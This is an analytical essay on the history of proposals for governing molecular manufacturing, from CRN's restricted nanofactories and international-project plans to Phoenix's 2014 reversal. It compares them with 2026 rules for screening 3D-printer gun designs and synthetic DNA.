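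Tom Craver, a member of CRN's task force, took the idea of blocks further in a 2006 essay, *Safer Molecular Manufacturing Through Nanoblocks*. He proposed limiting ordinary factories to assembling prefabricated blocks. A home machine would then need no fabricators, so a thief who broke its software could use it only to assemble blocks. It could multiply only as fast as someone supplied it with more of them. In this respect Craver's proposal returned to the limited assemblers of 1991. The drawback is that guarded plants would have to make the blocks and ship them to users, who could no longer produce everything at home from a cheap chemical. For security, this looks better than the original plan, especially in the first years.

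### Why the approved factory had to be cheap

Phoenix and Treder worried about too much control as well as too little. They argued that if people knew what nanofactories could do but couldn't get one, the demand would "virtually guarantee an uncontrollable black market". Someone would break into an approved factory or set up a second development project to build an unrestricted one. The approved factory therefore had to be widely available, and good enough that few people would bother with an illegal one.

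Reynolds had similarly argued that excessive regulation encourages secret development, and a later version of his study has a section headed "Overregulation Produces Underregulation". *Unbounding the Future* had also warned against rules so tight that people would have to break them to get anything done.

The argument is convincing as it applies to ordinary customers. Most people who want a cheap computer or a water filter do not care whether the machine that makes it could also make missiles. If the legal factory supplies what they want, an illegal dealer has far fewer customers and far fewer engineers willing to help.

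Phoenix and Treder's argument that cheap factories would leave fewer people with a motive to break the restrictions is less convincing for the people who worry governments most. A terrorist group or hostile army that wants a forbidden weapon will not settle for household goods. Wide distribution also gives these groups more machines to attack. If each attempt to break a factory has one chance in a million of succeeding, the chance that at least one of a million independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000, or about 63%. With ten million attempts it is more than 99.99%. Real attempts would not be independent, because the controller would learn from failures and the police would make arrests. Still, cheap factories give more people an opportunity to break the restrictions, an effect Phoenix and Treder did not discuss.

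### Could the controls be unbreakable?

Phoenix and Treder wrote that the control structure could probably be made "virtually unbreakable" with technologies already in use. They were thinking mainly of cryptography, and the claim is reasonable there, since nobody is likely to forge a well-made digital signature by calculation alone.

But an attacker has easier options than breaking the cryptography. The factory recognises genuine designs by the public key stored inside it, so a thief who replaced that key could make the factory accept designs the thief had signed. An employee might steal the library's private key. A designer might fool the approval software, or bribe an official to sign a dangerous design. The authors admitted that approval depended partly on human institutions.

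They also recognised that one success could be enough, because the obvious first use of an unrestricted factory is to make another. They cited Drexler's estimate that a tabletop factory could copy itself in an hour. At that rate, one stolen factory would become more than a million in 20 hours, if the thief could find the material and power. Switching factories off remotely would not help much by then, since the thief would have left the switch out of the copies.

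Phoenix and Treder compared their system to smart cards, digital mobile phones and digital rights management, the software locks that companies put on films, music and games. The comparison looks weaker now, because programmers, who had already broken the encryption on DVDs in 1999, went on to defeat many later locks. In 2010 hackers showed that Sony had reused a number that should have been random each time it signed software for its PlayStation 3 console. This elementary mistake let them work out the private key and sign their own programs.

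Locks that depend on a live connection have generally lasted longer, because the company can repair faults quickly and keep part of the program on its own computers. This supports the choice of a permanent link. But a nanofactory has all its machinery in the owner's house, and a breach would do far more damage than piracy does to a film company, which can lose some sales and stay in business.

*Unbounding the Future* set a more modest standard. It assumed that somebody would eventually escape the rules and build new weapons, and it proposed using regulation to gain time to develop defences. A restricted nanofactory might well do that for some years, particularly with Craver's change, but it would be rash to count on more.

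### Screening designs for printers and DNA machines

Governments have recently begun to try similar controls on real machines. In May 2026 New York became the first American state to pass a law aimed at stopping 3D printers from making guns. Lieb (2026), in *First-of-its-kind law in New York*, described how software might compare each design with a library of gun parts and reject anything too similar. The head of the 3D printing industry's association supported the law but predicted that it would not work, because criminals would alter their designs or print elsewhere. A digital rights campaigner worried that the software would reject harmless pipes and wall hooks.

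A nanofactory would avoid both mistakes at the point of manufacture because it would refuse to make anything unsigned. But the problem would return at the approval stage, where software approving a child's new robot without human help would have to recognise a disguised weapon part, as the printer laws now require software to do.

California's lawmakers were unsure whether it can. The law that the governor signed in September 2026, reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 2047* (2026), makes nothing compulsory until the standards body ASTM International publishes a standard for the blocking technology. State officials must start checking for one by July 2027 and can stop if there is still none in July 2029. Printers that people already own are exempt, according to Udinmwen's *California's new 3D printer law targets gun-making technology* (2026).

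DNA synthesis is a closer comparison, because it could produce a dangerous virus and some of the machines now fit on a laboratory bench. On 5 November 2026 the US government announced that researchers with federal funding must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers have to verify their customers and screen orders for dangerous sequences. The government had planned to introduce such a requirement in April 2025, according to the Arms Control Association's *Regulatory Gaps in Benchtop Nucleic Acid Synthesis Create Biosecurity Vulnerabilities*, but a presidential order that May called for a new version within 90 days, which ended up taking 18 months.

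Wang (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* ("New US rules on synthetic DNA"), reported objections from several biosecurity experts. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology pointed out that suppliers need to screen only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so a terrorist could order shorter pieces from several companies and join them. Nanofactory products have the same weakness if a user can combine approved products into a forbidden one. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States and only to new machines. The government encourages manufacturers to buy back old machines but does not require it.

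The policy also leaves out everyone without federal money, a gap that NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* urged Congress to close. (NTI is the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which works on biological risks as well as nuclear ones.)

Exempting old machines is tolerable for printers and DNA synthesisers, which wear out and cannot copy themselves, but a single exempt nanofactory could supply the world. Phoenix and Treder were therefore right to insist on careful security from the first nanofactory. Experience with DNA also gives some support to their point about black markets. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) write that by 2030 the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen their orders and customers, and wants genetic material to stay cheap and easy for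 legitimate users to get.

### The power of the central controller

If the controls worked, whoever ran them would know what every household made and where, and could refuse any request or turn off any factory. In a country that relied on nanofactories for medicine, tools and spare parts, this would give them extraordinary power over daily life. A government could use local restrictions to ban printing presses and private radios as easily as guns. Even the modest proposals for 3D printers have raised privacy fears, because some versions would send people's designs to a distant computer for checking.

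The danger is greater because Phoenix and Treder wanted the system to collect royalties and protect the interests of existing commercial and military institutions, as well as keep people safe. A controller with all these duties might reject a product because it threatened an important company, but claim that it was unsafe. Users would have trouble proving otherwise if they could not build the product to test it.

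Some changes would reduce the risk. The library could publish its reasons for each refusal, and several independent bodies could each hold part of the signing key, so that none could approve or ban a design alone. Factories could check designs without reporting who had asked for them, but this would also protect criminals' privacy and make it harder to notice someone ordering ten thousand cameras. *Safe Utilization* did not say who should hold these powers or who should supervise them, and left the system of administration to later papers.

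## One development program or many: from the 2003 call for international administration to the present

In the summer of 2003, Phoenix addressed who should run such a system. In *Molecular Manufacturing* (2003), an article for the *Public Interest Report* of the Federation of American Scientists, he suggested that the safest course might be "a single, international development effort". One project would develop the nanofactory, build strict technical limits into it and then distribute it widely. Phoenix thought this could get basic goods to poor countries quickly, let companies make money on other products, and perhaps help with arms control. But he said the plan depended on somebody stopping nations from developing molecular manufacturing on their own, where nobody could monitor them.

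In October 2003 the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology called for a new international body, because its founders believed that no existing organisation could manage all the benefits and risks. Treder said that creating it might take as long as twenty years at a worldwide level, "where things move slowly". Phoenix had estimated in his article that molecular manufacturing was no more than thirty years away, and perhaps only ten. So even if governments had started at once, the body might not have been ready until 2023, ten years after the technology could first have arrived. A large international development project, if the world needed one, would have to start even sooner.

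### Why a second project looked worse than the first

Phoenix expected the cost of developing a nanofactory to fall quickly. He guessed in 2003 that a successful project might cost billions of dollars and take several years, but that a decade later $100 million might be enough, which many companies and nations could afford. Several laboratories would then develop nanofactories, and control would be almost impossible.

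A second project's backers would also have the advantage of knowing that the machine works, and they might hire people who had helped build the first one. They would have no particular reason to copy the first project's restrictions, which makes independent development dangerous as well as easy.

Phoenix wrote that independent projects multiply many of the risks. As a rough illustration, if each project has a 10% chance of losing its designs to a thief, the chance of at least one theft among five projects is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. If each project belongs to a different country, the number of possible rivalries grows even faster, from one with two projects to ten with five.

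This assumes that one large project leaks no more than one small one, which is doubtful. An international project would employ people from many countries, who would eventually go home with what they had learned. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, leaked even though it was secret and involved only close allies. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British team, passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union, which tested its own bomb in 1949.

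In the 2005 essay *War, Interdependence, and Nanotechnology*, Treder gave an economic reason for worrying about many projects. Countries that can make everything they need have less reason to stay on good terms with their neighbours, and if development spread, many of them would also have huge arsenals. The danger from weapons is a reason to prefer a single project, but the loss of trade is not, because CRN's approved nanofactories would also let countries do without imports.

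### A navy officer's version of the plan

Vandermolen (2006), a US Navy intelligence officer, summarised CRN's proposal in *Molecular Nanotechnology and National Security*, an essay for the *Air & Space Power Journal*. A closely guarded crash project would have to produce a nanofactory before any competitor did. The project would then give restricted nanofactories to nations and organisations around the world, starting with the poorest regions. These would be the only approved nanofactories, so governments that wanted them would have a reason to give up their own projects.

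Vandermolen wanted an international organisation to run the development of molecular manufacturing, with the United States playing a major part. He thought a purely American project might fall behind competitors who could draw on scientists everywhere, and that the United States would be widely hated if it alone controlled the technology. He admitted that security in an international project would be "horrendously difficult" and that some groups would hide their work.

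The offer of free factories does little for anyone who wants weapons, whether a government or a private user. The organisation would also find it hard to threaten to withdraw the factories, because punishing a disobedient government means cutting off its people. Vandermolen saw a version of this problem when he considered making the factories depend on a special feedstock ingredient that the organisation could withhold. He realised that the feedstock would then be as precious as oil and the factories would no longer be a free gift.

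In 1946 the United States proposed that an international authority control all dangerous atomic work. The talks failed because the Americans would give up their bombs only once the controls were working, while the Soviet Union, which was trying to build its own, wanted them to destroy the bombs first. Phoenix expected the same difficulty with nanofactories, since a nation with an established project would be less willing to join an international one, so he wanted to start the international project before any nation had a project of its own.

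### The monopoly problem

In *Irresponsible Nanotechnology* (2006), Treder listed five aims for CRN. The first was to prevent an arms race, and the second was to keep any one nation, bloc of nations or multinational company from monopolizing the technology. These aims conflict, because the surest way to avoid a race is for one project to develop the technology first and stay ahead, which gives whoever runs that project a monopoly.

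An international project meets the second aim as Treder worded it, because it would not belong to any one nation, bloc or company. CRN also wanted everyone to have access to at least a basic nanofactory. But a restricted nanofactory in every home would not give people the power to build an unrestricted one. The administration would keep that power, and a strong member state or a few senior engineers might try to take it.

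By 2006 the founders had less faith in tight control. They told Cascio that even a worldwide dictatorship that locked the technology away would not be safe, because nobody could rely on the people in power not to be "insanely stupid". They thought an open approach would probably not be much more dangerous than a partly closed world, in which open-source designs were illegal but bootleg factories circulated anyway. They also thought people would be better able to develop defences under an open approach.

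They even doubted whether a million people with the technology would be much more dangerous than a thousand. If they were right, most of the danger would already exist once a thousand people had it. A single project would then be very useful if it kept that number very low, but not much use once the technology had spread.

### Who would enforce the rules?

Phoenix raised a more basic objection to his own plans in *The Need For Limits* (2006). Most proposals for governing molecular manufacturing, including CRN's, assumed they would operate within a larger system, such as the rule of law. But people with nanofactories might be powerful enough to make their own law, and institutions without nanofactories would be too weak to stop them.

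He considered what might keep such people in check and found all of it inadequate. Enlightenment values had developed when machines made each worker more valuable, and he feared these values would fade as automation made workers unnecessary. Ordinary decency would not last, because people who see cheaters go unpunished start to cheat too. Rivalry between leaders would probably end with one winner and massive oppression, or with computers fighting a war in which civilians were merely a burden.

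Phoenix concluded that the world needed a supreme power that would somehow limit itself. For this role, Drexler had proposed an automatic defence system called an "active shield", others had proposed an artificial intelligence, and Phoenix had suggested a government of people who had accepted changes to their biochemistry to curb some of their impulses. He admitted that all of these had problems. Openness and accountability might help, but only if the public keeps paying attention and investigators can trace harm to whoever caused it.

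The 2003 proposal has a serious problem. An administration able to overrule any nation with nanofactories has to be stronger than all of them, so nothing outside it could restrain it. As with the arms race, the worst time would be the first weeks or months, when one group is ahead, and the administration would need to be working by then.

It would also have to find hidden projects. In his 2003 article, Phoenix explained that a fairly small international effort had been able to control nuclear technology because it has only a few uses. Nouri and Chyba (2008), in *Biotechnology and biosecurity*, noted that inspectors monitor more than a thousand nuclear facilities, which are expensive and difficult to hide. Biology is a less encouraging example. The treaty against biological weapons has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a sophisticated biological weapons programme long after signing it.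 Governments began work on an inspection system in 1991, but this collapsed in 2001 when the United States withdrew its support.

Nouri and Chyba doubted that large-scale inspection would be very effective against a technology that small laboratories can use. The same doubt applies to molecular manufacturing, at least in its early stages. CRN's founders had said that some ways of developing it needed only the equipment of a small laboratory.

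Others doubted that anyone could be in charge of a technology in this way. In late 2005 Richard Jones took part in a discussion between scientists and members of the public at the Natural History Museum in London, where people worried about who controlled nanotechnology. He wrote in *Who's in charge?*, a post on his blog Soft Machines, that nobody has the power to start or stop a line of research in a globalised market economy. One commenter used this argument against CRN, writing that its founders thought in terms of "central control by international agencies", but that no single agent has unlimited power and new ideas spring up in many places. Another comment added that the new ideas would include weapons, which was why CRN wanted control.

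The objection fairly describes how research works, but governments occasionally collaborate on one big project. In November 2006 China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States agreed to build ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France. However, the members agreed only to share the work and the cost. The agreement does not stop anyone from developing fusion separately, and dozens of private companies are trying to. CRN needed governments to agree to prevent separate development of molecular manufacturing.

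### Plans for a world with several projects

CRN's task force also considered what might happen without an international project. In *Corporate Cornucopia* (2006), one contributor argued that a company would probably build the first nanofactory, because businesses had produced nearly all the significant new technologies of recent decades. Competitors would catch up within a few years, so the company would need to make money in the meantime without letting the technology spread.

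Much of the advice is about discouraging competitors. The company should keep its prices fairly low to make entering the market less tempting. It could go on spending heavily on nanofactory research for years after it had secretly succeeded, which would make the technology look more expensive than it was and keep many of the best experts busy. Meanwhile, it could sell diamonds and slightly better computer chips as if they were by-products of the research. Alternatively, it could share the technology with a few trusted partners to make the market look full.

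To discourage governments from seizing its factories, the company might deliberately put some in countries with little respect for private property. When one of these countries seized the factories, the company would destroy them and refuse to trade with that country, as a warning to others.

This amounts to the argument for a single project, with a company in charge and deception in place of a treaty. It would create the corporate monopoly that CRN wanted to prevent, and thousands of researchers would have to keep the secret. But a second project becomes much more likely once people learn how cheaply the first one succeeded, a point the paper made and the treaty plans mostly left out.

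Robert Freitas's plan could accommodate several projects. In "Molecular Manufacturing: Too Dangerous to Allow?" (2006), he proposed banning only the most dangerous systems and regulating the rest according to risk, as governments already do with fireworks and aircraft. Responsible groups would hurry to build defences while governments tried to slow down less responsible ones. Like Phoenix, he expected a general ban to fail, and he thought it would mainly hold back the people working on defence. It is hard to decide who counts as responsible, since the United States and China would presumably disagree. The plan also depends on defence being feasible, but Phoenix thought attack would be much easier.

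CRN's later work gave more attention to projects outside anyone's control. The first of eight scenarios it published in December 2007, reproduced in Nanowerk's *Secret military nanotechnology development* (2007), was about a secret military project. In *Nanotechnology as global catastrophic risk*, a chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Phoenix and Treder (2008) traced most of the danger to the availability and misuse of finished products. They favoured responsible development and more study of the risks. In the summary of a talk, Treder and Phoenix wrote only that some form of international regulation "may be required", a milder position than the 2003 call for international administration.

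### The reversal of 2014

In August 2014 Phoenix discussed two ways of developing molecular manufacturing with Nick Beckstead of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. According to GiveWell's notes, the first was a secret government project like the Manhattan Project. It could work on all the components at once and have designs ready to use as soon as the tools existed. Phoenix thought it might take as little as ten years. Other countries might have no warning, because the government could hire competent but little-known chemists and physicists, and nobody would notice when they stopped publishing.

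The other way was to leave the work to "makers", a public community of hobbyists and academics who would collaborate or compete informally. Phoenix's model was RepRap, a project that Adrian Bowyer started in 2005 to design a machine that could make all its own plastic parts. Phoenix thought that, with a well-planned start, makers had a reasonable chance of building things about a thousandth of a millimetre across within five years. They would probably use DNA that assembles itself into the right shapes, and they would need tiny motors and a cheap way of seeing objects too small for an ordinary light microscope.

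Phoenix expected these early tools to arrange billions of molecules per second and thought this stage would last perhaps five to ten years. At a billion carbon atoms per second, making a gram of product would take about 1.6 million years, so nobody could build an arsenal with these tools.

Phoenix now considered the makers' route safer than the secret project. It would have no military component, and it would be more gradual, giving society time to adjust. One country would also be less likely to get far enough ahead to set off an arms race or a pre-emptive attack.

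GiveWell recorded this as a reversal of his previous position but did not say what that position was. The obvious candidate is the single international project he proposed in 2003, although Phoenix was comparing makers only with a secret national project and could still have preferred an international project to both. He clearly gave up the idea that independent projects make things worse, since a community of makers consists of independent projects. The notes do not mention the restricted nanofactory, which would be difficult to combine with the makers' route because anyone using a published design could leave out the locks.

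The main weakness of the makers' route is its last stage. Phoenix said makers could not produce a nanofactory soon, because it would take too many resources and too much coordination. Somebody would still have to develop nanoscale computers, assembly lines to replace slow robot arms, and materials that were strong and conductive enough. He also expected many more people to start work once there was general agreement that the technology was possible. At that point a government could use the makers' published results to build a nanofactory in secret. In 2003 Phoenix had estimated that a nanofactory might follow the first self-copying assembler in well under a year, so development that had been slow and harmless could speed up just as it became dangerous.

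Even so, the makers' route has an advantage over the secret project. Other governments would have read the same results, so the leader would probably be months, not years, ahead of them. Whether that is close enough depends on how fast nanofactories can copy themselves.

Phoenix did not want anyone to act on his judgement alone, so he suggested that a private funder bring together experts to check whether a secret government project was likely to lead to a devastating war, and whether the technology was too dangerous even for makers to pursue. If they favoured the makers, the funder could hire a biochemist, a mechanical engineer, a physicist and perhaps an industrial designer to develop cheap kits for hobby groups. This is the most practical of his proposals, as it needs no treaty and little money. It would have been better if the experts were also asked whether an open international project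 would be safer than either a secret government project or the makers.

### The forecasts and the response

Phoenix's 2003 forecast for a nanofactory ranged from 2013, which passed without one, to 2033. *All About Bootstrapping* (Rawstern, 2003) gave a looser forecast that November, that a nanofactory would probably arrive within the lifetimes of "today's 50-somethings", the youngest of whom are now about 73. The Ottawa researchers can place carbon on silicon two atoms at a time, but they have not built a fabricator. Meeting the 2033 date would take much faster progress than anyone has made so far.

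Phoenix's biggest mistake was to overestimate how much attention molecular manufacturing would get. In 2003 he wrote that it would "surely become a priority within a few years", but by his own account, funding was still tiny in 2014. Nobody has spent the billions he thought a successful project might need, so his cost estimate remains untested.

His warning about secret projects is harder to judge. By his estimate, a project begun in 2014 could have finished by 2024, and he did not expect outsiders to notice. But a country with working nanofactories would have little reason to hide them for long, and no weapons made with them have appeared. Kosal likewise found in *Military Applications of Nanotechnology* that the predicted new class of weapons, able to change the balance of power between nations, had not yet arrived.

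A company is doing the leading work in 2026, with some government money, and is publishing its results. This fits neither of the routes that Phoenix described in 2014. It is closest to *Corporate Cornucopia*, though without the deception. Freitas and Merkle, who now work for the company, previously led the Nanofactory Collaboration, whose website now uses the past tense for its long-term goal of building a nanofactory.

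CRN's founders presented to the US Environmental Protection Agency and the National Academy of Sciences committee. Vandermolen urged the State Department to begin diplomatic groundwork for an international organisation. Governments were more willing to pay for experiments. In *British breakthrough highlights nanotech policy gap*, CRN welcomed a British research council's decision to fund three projects that it expected to do twenty years' work in a few years, but complained that policy was not keeping up.

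Treder thought it might take twenty years to set up an international body for molecular manufacturing. Those twenty years ended in October 2023, and there is still no such body. Open Philanthropy gave one likely reason in 2015, when its staff were "highly uncertain" that policy research would achieve much until more people agreed that the technology was feasible. A convincing demonstration is the best way to get that agreement. But if Phoenix was right about how quickly a nanofactory could follow, governments would then have only months to set up the international body.
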